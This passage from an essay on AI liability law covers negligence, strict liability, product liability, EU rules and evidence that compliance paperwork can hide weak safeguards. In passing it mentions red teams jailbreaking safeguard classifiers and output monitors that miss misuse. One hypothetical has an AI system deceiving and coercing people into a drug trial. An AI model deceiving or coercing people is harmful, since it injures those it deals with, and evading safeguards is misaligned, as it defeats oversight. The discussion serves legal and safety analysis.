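Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. Besides the Pennsylvania drug ruling, he cites Lord Reid, a British judge who wrote in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951) that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Social norms allow drivers to take the scenic route, but they don't allow a company to release dangerous software because nobody knows how to make it safe. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that offered this excuse would invite punitive damages. He found no AI developer that had tried it in reply to a complaint about a model's dangerous behaviour. They all said they had taken reasonable precautions. *Acting with AI* notes that a 2025 California law also stops developers from using an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

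This is a good answer to the claim that negligence law cannot deal with such failures, but it does not help a victim if the release was justified. If a model greatly speeds up medical research and has the best safeguards available, a jury could reasonably find that a careful company would have released it, and a person hurt by a rare successful misuse would get nothing. Weil would make the developer compensate that person as a cost of doing business. An English court took the same view in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a steam traction engine set fire to a haystack. The judge thought that if the owner's profits could not cover the damage, the public would be better off without the machine. Ramakrishnan doubts that markets work so neatly, and suspects that liability has already driven some useful vaccines off the market.

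### The test for abnormal danger

Courts could adopt strict liability without a new statute by ruling that frontier AI development is an abnormally dangerous activity. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, such an activity must be uncommon and create a highly significant risk even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI with dynamite blasting, a standard example. Weil considers training frontier models clearly uncommon because of the computing power it needs, so the argument would be about the risk. He accepts that such a ruling would significantly extend existing law.

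Ramakrishnan expects the argument from rarity to weaken as more companies build models with the same abilities. Misuse is another obstacle, because courts want the danger to come from the activity itself. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's supreme court refused to hold a handgun maker strictly liable, because the danger came from improper use of the gun. A developer would make the same argument about a computer worm. These obstacles apply only to courts, so a legislature could still pass something like the Future of Life Institute's bill.

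If a court did apply the test, safeguard records could hurt even a careful developer. A report that skilled testers eventually broke every design they attacked is good evidence that reasonable care does not remove the risk. A developer defending a negligence claim might argue that no available safeguard would have stopped the criminal, but that argument would also help the plaintiff prove that the activity is abnormally dangerous.

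### Insurance and near misses

Strict liability gives a company little reason to prevent losses larger than its assets, as in the example of the firm with $5 billion. Weil had already proposed two remedies in his 2024 essay replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung.

One option is compulsory liability insurance, with larger policies for models that have more dangerous abilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it bought a policy or raised enough capital to insure itself. Insurers would presumably want evidence of safety before setting a price, so the developer would have to show an underwriter its red-team reports before release. A company with weak safeguards would pay more even if nobody misused its model.

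It is doubtful that insurers could price these risks. Ramakrishnan points out that a general-purpose model can be misused in so many different ways that the misuses are hard to foresee and therefore hard to insure. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues that wider liability would make it substantially more expensive to compensate victims through insurance. His argument appears in the papers for the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project he and Ramakrishnan are leading to draft principles for courts.

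Weil's other remedy is to award punitive damages for near misses. In his example, a company tells an AI system to run a drug trial, and the system deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. Jurors also find that deploying the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which no company could pay for. The expected cost of that risk is

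0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

so each of the hundred plaintiffs would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The developer would pay for the catastrophe it risked while it still had the money.

Taking care would not excuse the developer from liability under this scheme, but its records could change the punitive damages. If test results persuaded the jurors that the chance of catastrophe was 0.05 percent, the damages would fall to $500 million. The jurors would have to estimate a tiny probability, mostly from the developer's own evidence, and a small error would change the damages by hundreds of millions of dollars. Weil admits that this is a formidable problem, but points out that regulators face it too, and must make their estimates before any system has failed.

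Current law would not allow such awards in most cases. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards that are many times the compensation. In Weil's example, the award is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional.

The scheme also fails if catastrophes happen without smaller accidents first. Weil worries that developers might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. A developer could block the crude attacks that amateurs try and leave a weakness that only an expert in biology could exploit. Weil would therefore base the punitive damages largely on how closely the risk of small accidents is connected to the risk of catastrophe.

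Other scholars would use strict liability more selectively. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes a federal compensation scheme, modelled on workers' compensation, that would replace state tort claims for certain AI harms. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would choose among negligence, product liability, strict liability and new statutes according to the use of AI and the type of harm.

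### Whether an AI model is a product

Plaintiffs can already claim strict liability under product liability law, without any of these reforms. That law applies to AI only if the model, or the app that contains it, is a product rather than a service.

The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had been using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the product liability claims. The order treats the app as a product where the claims concern defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In July the judge declined to allow an early appeal on the question, according to the National Law Review, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.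 The ruling is therefore one trial judge's view at an early stage of the case, which other courts need not follow.

Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was one. In 2023 a federal judge in California treated certain features of social media platforms as products, while a state judge there ruled that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes *Garcia* as part of a trend in which courts look at how particular features work instead of asking whether software in general is a service. Ramakrishnan still considers the question open because no state court has clearly resolved it.

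A California court may have to decide this question soon. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI for joint handling in February 2026. Congress could also settle the question through the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would give victims a federal right to sue AI developers based on product liability principles.

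A complaint about a weak classifier concerns how the developer built the app, so it should fit the *Garcia* ruling fairly well. But some safeguards may not be part of a product. Ramakrishnan imagines a separate model that checks the output of all a developer's other models for signs of misuse but sends nothing back to them. The developer does not sell that monitor. If it misses a cyberattack, the victim may have a negligence claim but no product liability claim. A classifier that blocks answers before the user sees them is much easier to describe as a component of the product. It seems arbitrary for a victim's rights to depend on how the developer connected its safeguards.

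### Two tests for a defective design

American courts use two main tests for a defective design. The consumer-expectations test treats a product as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The risk-utility test compares the dangers of the design with its benefits, and in many states the plaintiff has to prove that a safer design was feasible at reasonable cost.

The consumer-expectations test can defeat victims' claims in misuse cases because the consumer is the criminal. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, in which the bombers made their explosive from fertilizer, victims sued a fertilizer manufacturer. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court dismissed the claim because the victims could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect.

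The risk-utility test is closer to negligence, and safeguard records matter a great deal under it. Suppose a developer was still using separate input and output classifiers after its own red team had tested the production design that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The test report would show that the newer design cost much less to run, refused less ordinary traffic and had fewer serious vulnerabilities, though the vulnerability counts were small. The developer would already have built an alternative design, so the victim would hardly need an expert to propose one.

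The same report could help the developer if the crime took place before the report was written. Many states let a manufacturer argue that its product was state of the art, meaning that no safer design was feasible when it made or sold the product. A report dated three months after the crime suggests that the better classifier was not ready in time. A report showing that testers broke every available design also supports the developer, since it suggests that no alternative would have stopped the criminal.

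It is less clear which date should count for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. California's jury instruction refers to the alternatives that were feasible "at the time of manufacture". That time is easy to establish for a ladder, but a developer can replace a model's classifier in any week. If the court uses the model's release date, a developer could rely on an old red-team report long after better safeguards became available. The date of the criminal's conversation with the model would be more sensible, but the wording of the instruction doesn't settle which date applies.

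California also reverses part of the burden of proof. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a construction worker was hurt while operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground. The state's supreme court held that once a plaintiff proves that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that the manufacturer has most of the relevant technical evidence. The same is true of AI developers.

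The burden of proof matters most when the records are poor. If nobody measured how often a classifier failed, a victim in a state that requires proof of a safer design will probably lose. In California, the developer would have to justify its design without those measurements and could lose as a result. California's rule therefore gives developers a financial reason to test and to keep the results. The victim must still show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, which is difficult if the criminal could have used another model.

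Installing safeguards may create a further risk of strict liability for developers. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, explains that the *Restatement (Third)* treats a product as malfunctioning when it departs from what the manufacturer intended. An airbag that works as specified has not malfunctioned, even if the passenger is hurt. But a developer specifies an AI safeguard by its goal, such as "filter harmful content", so every harmful answer that gets through departs from what the developer intended. The developer would be strictly liable for each one, however good the filter was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

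He proposes returning to consumer expectations. Consumers who have read an adequate warning do not expect a filter to catch everything, so a single failure would not prove a defect. Published recall figures could be part of the warning. This approach works better for users than for bystanders, because a person whose computer is destroyed by a worm has probably never read the system card. A court would have to decide what she could reasonably expect from a product she did not choose to use.

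### Product liability in the European Union

American courts are still debating whether software is a product, but the European Union's Directive 2024/2853 expressly counts it as one. Its introductory recitals mention AI systems and software used through the cloud. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs older products. Free and open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside commercial activity.

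Under the new directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The recitals refer to the expectations of the public at large, so the worm's victim would not face the argument about what a farmer expects of fertilizer. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, though they need not have bought or used the product. They can recover for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes and property that the owner uses only for work. If a worm destroyed a family's photographs, the family could claim for them. A hospital could not claim for its ruined servers, but a patient injured by the failure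 could claim for the injury.

The directive's rules on evidence make safeguard records especially important. European courts have traditionally given claimants much less access to a company's documents than American courts give through discovery. Now a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

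The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the developer has, so a company that never tested its classifiers would have little to disclose. As a partial remedy, the directive requires courts to presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A transcript of the model writing a worm might be enough to show that likelihood. The developer could then contest the presumption with its test results, but it would have little evidence to offer if it had not tested thoroughly.

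Crimes by other people do not reduce the developer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. A jailbreak looks similar, but the victim must first show that the model was defective. In judging that, courts must consider the model's reasonably foreseeable use, which the recitals extend to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the behaviour of a child or a distracted machine operator. A deliberate crime is much harder to fit into that wording, so courts will have to decide how much protection against criminals the public is entitled to expect.

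A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test for this development-risk defence is the most advanced knowledge available, so a clean red-team report is not enough if other researchers had already published the attack. Knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product, for example through updates, also counts. Once a developer that hosts its own model receives a credible report of a jailbreak, it can hardly claim that the weakness was undiscoverable. Member states may restrict or abolish the defence.

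The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims who sue on the basis of fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. If a worm destroys a business's servers, the business therefore has to rely on national negligence law or its equivalent, without the proposed disclosure orders or presumption.

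### What records of care still do

When a plaintiff brings both strict liability and negligence claims, as in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the jury will hear about the developer's care even though the strict liability claims do not depend on it. A good record of safeguards can then defeat more than one claim. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that jurors who found no defect in a car's design could not also find that the company had designed it negligently.

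Care also affects how much a losing developer pays. Punitive damages remain possible under strict liability, and Ramakrishnan expects evidence of serious carelessness to increase awards for pain and suffering too. Prompt fixes and honest test reports can keep the damages closer to the victim's actual loss.

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to show that better testing or safeguards would have prevented her injury, but she still has to prove that the model made a difference to the crime. A defendant's carelessness can make causation easier to prove, as it did in *Zuchowicz*. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. A federal appeals court held the shipowner liable for full damages, although nobody could prove that a search would have saved the sailor.

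Ramakrishnan predicts that judges would keep making such judgments under strict liability without admitting it, or would dismiss more cases for lack of proof that the model contributed. If he is right, a developer with a poor safety record would find it harder to persuade a judge that the criminal could have committed the crime without its model.

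## The case that documentation duties produce paperwork, and the evidence from other industries

If a developer's records affect how much it has to pay, it has a reason to keep records that look good in court. That protects the public only if those records reflect good safeguards, and scholars who have studied older compliance duties in employment, corporate crime and privacy think such records often don't.

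### How the form of compliance spreads

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but did not specify how employers should prevent it. Employers wrote anti-discrimination policies, set up complaint procedures and appointed equal-opportunity officers, partly to show that they took the law seriously. Other employers copied them. Lawyers told their clients that these structures would protect them from lawsuits, then made the same argument to judges. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) describes how judges in time came to infer from the mere presence of these structures that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman called the process legal endogeneity, because the organisations the law is supposed to control end up shaping what it means.

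The same thing could happen with AI safeguards. A developer decides what its red team will test and writes the report. A court that cannot judge the testing may accept the report because it resembles those of other leading developers. Smaller companies then copy the format, which becomes industry custom, and the next court has more reason to accept it.

*Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a New York employment case, shows how little a compliance structure may need to do to satisfy a court. A woman said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's complaint procedure required her to complain first to that same supervisor and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged the flaw but still ruled for the employer, on the ground that "any reasonable policy will do".

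*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) measured how often this kind of reasoning accompanies a win for the employer. The study took a random sample of 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999, and trained law students recorded how the judge had treated each policy or procedure. A judge "deferred" to a policy or procedure by counting it as evidence against discrimination without seriously examining whether it worked. In the appeals courts, the share of opinions with at least one such deferral rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. In the trial courts, it passed 35 percent by 1999.

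After adjusting for the type of case, the kind of plaintiff and the year, Krieger and colleagues estimate that each structure a judge deferred to cut the employee's odds of at least a partial win by about two thirds (a change of −1.10 in the log-odds). In an otherwise even case, the employee's chance would fall from 50 percent to 25 percent. If the judge had instead examined the structure and found it adequate, the chance would fall to 23 percent, so an unexamined policy helped the employer nearly as much as one the judge had examined and found adequate.

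These are correlations in written opinions, and a judge who had already decided for the employer might have mentioned the policy to justify the ruling. Krieger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared opinions by the same judge, and in rulings where the law forbade judges to draw inferences in the employer's favour, which makes deliberate justification less likely. But they did not measure which employers had discriminated, so the study cannot show how many of the rulings were wrong.

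Even if courts defer only partly to a company's documents, the effect on its incentives can be large. Suppose a developer expects to pay $20 million a year in damages over misuse. For $1 million it can produce impressive documents that halve what courts make it pay. For $8 million it can build better classifiers that prevent half of the crimes. Without the documents, the classifiers would save $10 million and be worth building. With the documents, expected damages are already down to $10 million, so the classifiers would save only $5 million and the company would not build them. If courts gave the documents no weight until somebody had shown that the safeguards worked, the company would build the classifiers.

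### Cosmetic compliance

*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), by the law professor Kimberly Krawiec, finds the same weakness in several other fields where a compliance programme can reduce a company's liability. Under federal sentencing guidelines, for example, a convicted company can get a lower penalty if it had an effective programme for preventing crime. The paper argues that the outward signs of an effective programme are easy to imitate, and that courts struggle to judge after the fact whether it worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore buy a programme and keep breaking it. Honest companies also lose, because they have to buy expensive programmes of doubtful value to avoid looking careless when something goes wrong.

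Krawiec found only three large studies of whether programmes like those in the sentencing guidelines reduce lawbreaking, and none showed that they did. One compared the ethics codes of 485 corporations with the actions four federal agencies took against them from 1973 to 1980, and found little relationship. Another, on workplace safety, found that companies with more of the recommended structures had more wilful and repeated violations. Its researchers speculated that managers were using the programmes to hide their own involvement.

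That last result may have another explanation, because a company that has been caught several times has more reason to set up a programme. Krawiec concludes only that the evidence is too weak to justify the legal rewards. She accepts that most managers probably want to prevent violations and that some use their programmes for that purpose.

For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Ari Waldman, another law professor, interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff at technology companies about how such programmes work in practice. Under European privacy law, companies are supposed to assess the risks that their use of data creates for the people concerned. Waldman's interviewees knew this, but a deputy general counsel told him that many programmes focused on risks to the company, such as fines, lawsuits and having to testify before Congress. An assessment meant to protect users can then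 become paperwork that serves the company.

Waldman concedes that the change of emphasis has one advantage, which is that executives who ignore an appeal to users' rights will take seriously a possible fine of 4 percent of global revenue. An AI safety team may likewise get more staff by warning about lawsuits than by warning about harm to strangers' computers. But the team may spend its time on the risks most likely to reach a court, and a fraud that takes $300 from each of 50,000 pensioners may never lead to a lawsuit.

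Waldman spoke to a small group of people, many of them at industry conferences, so his research is better evidence of how paper compliance happens than of how common it is. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* more directly compares what companies write with what their software does. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an arrangement that had let companies send personal data to the United States. The study examined how more than 2,500 apps in the Spanish Google Play store responded, and found that their privacy policies diverged from their data transfers. It argues that research based on companies' reports about themselves may systematically understate how often they break the rules. A court that relies on a developer's account of its classifiers without testing the classifiers could make the same mistake.

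### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached a hot duct in a part of the fuselage that had no fire-extinguishing system. The danger had existed for decades. Engineers had fitted one hot duct in about 1969, added another in about 1979 and installed permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989.

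The British military had also paid for a document that should have identified the danger. Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft, a structured argument of the kind some AI developers now write about their safeguards. BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had built the Nimrod, did the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case. A Ministry of Defence team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence company, was the independent adviser.

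*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, calls the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that the task was finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The Ministry of Defence's team failed to read the reports carefully and later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

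In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The inquiry thought this should have been a warning, but the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway and treated the safety case as form-filling.

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the Nimrod safety case had taken four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at the base where the Nimrods flew had helped to write it, and very few people there knew it existed. He thought such documents had become "positively dangerous" because they made people feel safe. Many gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, were written to argue that the equipment was safe instead of to look for ways it might not be, and then went unused. Auditors checked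 whether the writers had followed the right process but seldom asked whether the argument was any good.

The inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the hazard and prevented the loss. But the flawed safety case was not the only cause. Haddon-Cave lists seven factors, including the original design, a history of fuel leaks that people had come to regard as normal, budget cuts and the age of the aircraft. The ministry might have missed the danger even with no safety case. The document contributed to the loss by letting each of three organisations believe that one of the others had checked.

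Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter and having the people who operate and maintain the equipment help write them. He also wanted the military to stop outsourcing the work to industry. AI developers could follow most of this advice by involving the engineers who run the classifiers and the staff who investigate suspicious accounts. Outside audits are compatible with the advice about outsourcing if the auditors question the company's reasoning and don't supply it.

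The reforms did not completely solve the problem. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator set up after the inquiry, wrote in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that safety cases were still "all too often" just stores of evidence with no argument connecting it. The manual now asks staff to make a clear argument and keep it up to date throughout the aircraft's life.

### A written policy that Cox did not carry out

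Courts sometimes check whether a company's practice matched its documents, especially when a statute tells them to. US copyright law gives internet providers a safe harbor from claims over what their customers copy. To qualify, a provider must have "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Cox Communications, a large provider, had such a policy in writing. A customer faced increasingly severe measures with each complaint, and after the thirteenth, Cox would suspend the account and consider terminating it, according to *Fourth Circuit Orders New Trial in BMG v Cox Copyright Case*.

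The music company BMG sued the internet provider Cox over customers who shared its songs. According to Seiver (2018), BMG alleged that Cox had blocked and ignored 1.8 million infringement notices from BMG's agent, Rightscorp. Discovery produced emails in which Cox managers discussed reactivating customers soon after terminating them. Cox terminated only 21 accounts from September 2012 to October 2014, and at most four of those terminations were for infringement, since Venable (2018) reports that 17 were for unpaid bills or excessive bandwidth use.

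A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that Cox did not qualify for the safe harbor. Judge Motz's opinion (2018) found that Cox had failed to carry out its policy "in any consistent or meaningful way" (quoted in WILMap, 2018). Cox had to prove that it met the conditions, so gaps in its evidence counted against it. The court still threw out BMG's $25 million judgment and ordered a new trial, because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong test for contributory infringement (liability for helping someone else infringe).

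This is a better result than the sceptics would predict. The court compared Cox's written policy with account records and internal emails, and the policy gave Cox no protection. This was possible because the statute required providers to implement their policies, Cox had to prove it had done so, and the plaintiff could afford years of litigation. A state that offered AI developers a safe harbor could copy the first two conditions, but it would have more trouble with the third, because the victim of a computer worm is unlikely to have as much money for litigation as a music company.

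The Supreme Court later made the safe harbor much less important. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), which arose from a similar suit by other music companies, it held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing that some customers were infringing and continuing to serve them is not enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority's rule would make the safe harbor obsolete, since providers would face little liability for it to protect them from.

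That objection applies to any safe harbor, because a company will pay for good safeguards to earn legal protection only if it would otherwise face a serious risk of losing in court. *Cox v. Sony* is about copyright and does not change negligence law, under which failing to act on a known danger can be enough for liability. But AI developers will probably cite it to argue that a company offering a general-purpose service should not have to pay for what criminals do with it. If courts or legislatures accepted that argument for AI misuse, a scheme like Ball's would give developers little protection they didn't already have.

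### Responsible Care and the Clean Air Act

Two court cases and an air crash cannot show how often safety programmes fail, so studies that measured results across many companies deserve more weight. Some of the best evidence comes from the chemical industry. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the main US trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. In the programme's early years, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association had no explicit penalties for those that didn't.

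King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. They used the toxic releases that a few thousand US plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, adjusted for each plant's size and the kind of chemicals it made. Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to join, and after joining, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's good reputation without doing the work it calls for.

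Because dirtier companies chose to join, the comparison does not prove that the programme slowed any company down. It does make it hard to argue that membership was a sign of better performance, which is the argument a developer would make in court about a similar membership.

The same programme had much better results in a study of accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) examined nearly 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. After adjusting for companies' choice to join, they estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69 percent. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and can kill its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, codes of practice work better when the company already has a strong reason to want the result.

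Misuse of AI is more like pollution in this respect, since the harm falls mainly on strangers, but it can also hurt the developer. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its newest model after Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. A developer that expects to lose sales after a serious jailbreak has a commercial reason to prevent one, whatever courts think of its records.

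*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when companies keep promises to police themselves, using US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency had a policy under which facilities could get lower penalties if they looked for, reported and fixed their own violations. Short and Toffel treated signing up to self-police as a promise and checked whether compliance then improved.

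Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor history of compliance. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

This evidence supports the main reply to the sceptics, that records make companies safer when somebody inspects the practices behind them, but it also complicates that reply. The threat of punishment can lead a company to make promises that it then neglects, so regular inspection seems to help more than the threat itself. The companies that most need to improve are also the least likely to do so voluntarily, which is a problem for any scheme that developers can choose to join.

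Research on employment supports the same conclusion. Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, which found that diversity training and networking programmes did little to improve the position of women and minorities. Agreements that set hiring or promotion goals, enforced by a federal office, did increase the number of women and minority managers. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's later book, leaves it to future research to establish when symbolic structures become effective. Two good candidates for those conditions are a measurable goal and someone with the power to check it.

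The evidence on safety cases is weaker on both sides. Sujan et al. (2016) note that critics blame poor safety cases for encouraging a "tick-box" approach, and that some studies find little evidence that safety cases help regulators oversee companies. Wilkinson defends safety cases in a reply to the engineer Nancy Leveson, whose criticism he took to imply that industry liked them because they were commercially convenient. He objects that they are neither cheap nor easy, and that they make operators take much more responsibility for managing their own risks. This is a fair answer about motives, but an expensive safety case can still fail, as Nimrod's did.

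Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic than the sceptics and argue that thorough documentation can make AI development safer while reducing developers' liability. They point to aviation software, where companies must keep traceable records throughout the software's life and authorities audit them. They also cite interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that thorough governance records could significantly reduce a nuclear operator's liability. Lower liability is weak evidence of greater safety, however, because Edelman's employers also reduced their liability with records. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge the risk of empty compliance, citing research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that staff could overlook uncomfortable facts while formally complying with every procedure.

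### Doctors, guidelines and data breaches

None of those studies tested what happens when the law rewards good practice with protection from lawsuits. Research in medicine comes closer, because doctors have long asked for a safe harbor if they follow accepted treatment guidelines. Kachalia and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Health Affairs* how such a rule would have affected malpractice claims in Oregon. They reviewed 266 claims from 2002 to 2009 and checked whether a relevant guideline existed, whether the doctor had followed it, and whether protection would have changed the result. The rule would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in only about 1 percent of claims.

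Guidelines cover specific decisions, and most of the claims were about something else or about doctors who had not followed the guideline. Kachalia and colleagues thought the rule's greatest effect might be on patient safety, if the promise of protection led more doctors to follow guidelines. But they were applying a hypothetical rule to old claims, so they could not observe whether it would change what doctors did.

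An AI safe harbor based on detailed technical standards might have a similarly small effect on lawsuits. A standard for blocking known jailbreaks on biology questions would not help a developer whose model wrote a computer worm. Vaguer standards would cover more cases, but they would also make it much easier for a developer with poor safeguards to qualify.

The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied a stronger form of protection in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). During the study period, active-duty members of the US military could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their family members could. Everyone could sue over treatment in civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber compared these groups and also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. They found what they call suggestive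 evidence that immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients.

The result gives the sceptics some support, since it suggests that fear of lawsuits leads doctors to do work that doesn't make patients healthier. It also casts some doubt on the idea that immunity makes professionals careless. However, the doctors still saw their patients in person, answered to military superiors and had professional standards to uphold. An AI developer never meets the victims of misuse, so it might respond to immunity differently. A false positive is perhaps the closest AI equivalent of an unnecessary test, since a developer that fears lawsuits may refuse thousands of harmless requests to avoid one embarrassing failure.

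Cybersecurity law is even closer to AI safeguards because the defendant's precautions are technical and the harm comes from a criminal. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business can defend itself against certain tort claims over a data breach if it followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as one of NIST's. Utah passed a similar law in 2021, and Connecticut passed one that protects businesses only from punitive damages.

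Nobody seems to have convincingly measured whether these laws reduced breaches, and doing so would be difficult. Companies with customers in many states gain little from a defence in one of them, and a company that improves its security may discover and report breaches that it would previously have missed. Neither supporters nor critics of AI safe harbors can therefore use cybersecurity to show whether the idea works.

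### Which lessons apply to AI safeguards

Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff lacked influence and when the case depended on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly. Both conditions hold when a single victim accuses a large AI developer of careless testing. California's SB 813 could add to the risk of deference, since it makes even a poor audit relevant in court. However, nobody has yet shown that courts defer to AI safety records. The employment studies drew on decades of rulings by judges, while juries will decide many AI cases that reach trial.

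Safeguards are also easier to check than an employer's motives. If a developer has kept the version of the classifier that was running on the day of the crime, an expert can send it the criminal's prompts, and a few thousand others, and see what it blocks. No expert can rerun a manager's decision to see whether it was discriminatory. A legislature that wanted to avoid compliance that exists only on paper could require developers to preserve those classifier versions, with their settings, for several years. That would probably help a court more than another description of the testing process.

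Outsiders can test many safeguards before any lawsuit, too. Only a handful of engineers could have examined the Nimrod's fuel system, whereas anybody with an account can try to jailbreak a public model. A developer that exaggerates the strength of its refusal training is likely to be embarrassed within days. But an outsider cannot see whether staff read the alerts from a monitoring system, how long a banned user stays banned, or whether a vetted customer should have passed the vetting. Paper compliance is more likely in those areas, which are also where Cox failed.

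Records of AI safeguards go out of date much faster than a careful record of the Nimrod aircraft would have. The danger in the Nimrod had existed for decades, so a careful document written in 2004 would still have been correct in 2006, whereas an equally careful report on a classifier can be wrong within a month if somebody publishes a new attack. Even an honest developer could end up with misleading paperwork if its duty is to write a report before release and file it.

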